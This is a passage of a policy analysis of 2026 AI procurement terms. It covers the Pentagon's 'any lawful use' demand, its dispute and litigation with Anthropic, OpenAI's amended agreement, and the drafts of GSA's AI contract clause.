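Facchini coded the documents alone, with help from a language model, and looked only at public terms, though large customers may negotiate better ones. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to ask for notice of material changes, a right to leave if the model drifts, and a return to the earlier version as a possible remedy. This advice suggests what lawyers find missing from standard technology contracts, but not how many customers get it. The providers' standard terms probably persist because the providers like them, since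 they could add a promise of stability at any time.

### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the Trump administration's preferred title for the Secretary of Defense), issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) on January 9. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

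Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of models that don't reliably do what people intend.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only limit on what the military may do with a model. Suppose an agency lawfully buys records of where people's phones have been and uses a model to track millions of citizens with them. The model's supplier could object if its contract banned mass surveillance, but not if it had accepted "any lawful use". A supplier that accepted the clause would also have no say if the law later became more permissive.

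Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the dispute that followed as one over terms the two sides had already agreed to.

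Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarising a later court opinion, reports that on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. The company refused on February 26. Within a week, President Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic.

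### The arguments and the court rulings

The government's main argument is that a private company shouldn't be able to veto military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This concern is reasonable because the military may depend on a model during a battle.

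Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Anthropic was worried about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In court, the company argued that the supply chain risk designation was retaliation for its refusal to remove safety limits. It also pointed out that the Pentagon was calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

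The concern about a veto is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in unrelated civilian work.

Two federal courts have reached different results because the government relied on two separate legal powers. A judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in March and found one designation unlawful in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record supporting the government's actions "slim". The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it could not perform work the Pentagon considered authorised.

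On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in mid-November. By then the Pentagon had probably finished moving its classified work from Anthropic's models to others. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that officials expected to finish within weeks.

The rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and don't settle whether suppliers should accept "any lawful use". But they show that requiring a supplier's consent to contract changes can offer little protection. The Pentagon couldn't delete Anthropic's restrictions without the company's agreement, so it ended the contracts.

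Anthropic's refusal is also one of the clearest cases of a firm commitment surviving heavy pressure. In the same month, the company dropped its promise to pause training until its security was strong enough, although no customer had demanded the change. It then kept two restrictions that it said could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Lock-in can't explain the difference, because Anthropic could have deleted the restrictions by saying yes to Hegseth but evidently still wanted them.

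### How quickly OpenAI's contract changed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in late February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and amended it within days under public scrutiny. By comparison, bond lawyers took almost three years after the New York ruling to start revising the pari passu clause in large numbers.

Several differences make the comparison less surprising. The agreement had two parties, who were already talking to each other. It was new, so amending it cast no doubt on older contracts. Critics objected before anyone had relied on the wording for long. A hasty contract may therefore be easiest to correct in its first days, before other documents copy it. But a quick amendment shows only that the parties were willing to change the text, not that the new text was strong. Outsiders would also struggle to check how the military used a model on classified systems.

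### A standard clause for civilian agencies

On March 6, eight days after Anthropic's refusal, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, proposed a standard clause for civilian AI contracts. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden any conflicting terms from the supplier.

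The wording resembles Hegseth's, but that doesn't prove GSA copied it. The draft was dated February, and GSA was also implementing earlier White House guidance on buying AI.

The draft was unclear about refusals. It banned them but said that the ban did not require suppliers to retrain a model. Models often refuse requests because of their training, so a supplier might have broken the clause through behaviour it had no duty to change. The draft also required suppliers to warn the government within seven days if they weakened a model's "safety guardrails". GSA apparently wanted both to override suppliers' restrictions and to know when suppliers relaxed them.

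GSA at first allowed two weeks for comments. After companies asked for more time, it extended the deadline and dropped plans to include the clause in its next contract update. It published a new draft in June and a final version in late September. The table compares the first draft with later texts, using summaries from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

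| Provision | First draft, March 2026 | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | June: only the purposes and scope of the contract |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden | June: suppliers must maximise their use of American models |
| Neutrality | No partisan judgments or "ideological dogmas" | Final: reasonable efforts to make factual answers accurate and objective |
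| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Final: at any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | No cap | Final: at most 25% of the affected order |
| Warning about weaker guardrails | Within seven days | Final: within seven days |
| Conflict with the supplier's terms | GSA's clause prevails | Final: GSA's clause prevails |

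The narrower licence matters most for the limits suppliers set on how their models are used. Suppose a supplier that bans mass surveillance sells an agency a model to summarise benefit claims. Under the March draft, the agency could also have used the model for any lawful surveillance. Under the June draft, surveillance falls outside the contract, so the ban never conflicts with it. Will's account of the final clause mentions no return to the broader licence. But if an agency bought a model specifically for surveillance, GSA's clause would presumably still override the ban.

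Suppliers may have won this protection mostly for commercial reasons. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and stronger protection for suppliers' intellectual property. It also asked GSA to reduce the cost of compliance and to change duties that developers of open-weight models could not meet.

The commitment to warn about weaker guardrails is fairly strong. It specifies the supplier, the trigger and a deadline, and the government may run its own automated tests of the model. The supplier still decides whether a change is "material". Government customers now have a right to be told about weakened safeguards, whereas readers of a safety framework often have to compare two versions themselves to find such changes.

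### Whether one buyer can set the standard

If a powerful buyer makes every supplier accept the same clause, no supplier has to worry about going first, as bond lawyers do. The clause then works as a coordination event, except that suppliers must follow it.

GSA's clause is already close to a standard. It took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing programme in November. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The clause is officially a temporary departure from GSA's regulations until formal rulemaking, which has no date, but temporary wording can last, as the computing threshold from Biden's executive order did.

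It is less clear that "any lawful use" has become a standard term. Hegseth's deadline passed in July. On October 20 the Pentagon issued standard contract language for AI. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes wording on truthfulness and neutrality that each part of the department can adapt, but doesn't mention lawful use. The department may have put "any lawful use" into individual contracts without publishing a common text.

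A standard clause can override a supplier's limits on how its AI is used, even if the supplier is free to negotiate. GSA's first draft let an agency and a supplier agree to change the licence for a particular order. But a supplier that asked for an exception would have drawn attention to itself, and few companies would want to do that after what happened to Anthropic.

Smaller suppliers may have no room to negotiate with anyone. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the government. The first draft of the clause would have required the company to guarantee that its AI provider complied, even though the company had bought the model on terms it couldn't negotiate. If enough suppliers faced this conflict, AI companies would have a reason to change their standard terms.

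Private buyers could also copy parts of the clause. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that they ask for notice of model changes, early access to the replacement model and a right to test it, though they shouldn't expect to have GSA's bargaining power. AI companies will already have to provide these things to the government, so offering them to other buyers may cost little. Under the GDPR, companies were more likely to extend protections to Americans when doing so cost little. By the same reasoning, advance notice should spread more easily than a promise to keep a model unchanged.

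The September court ruling may make flawed clauses harder to correct. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. OpenAI amended its agreement within days under public scrutiny, and a supplier that keeps its objections private will have less public pressure to help it get a clause changed.
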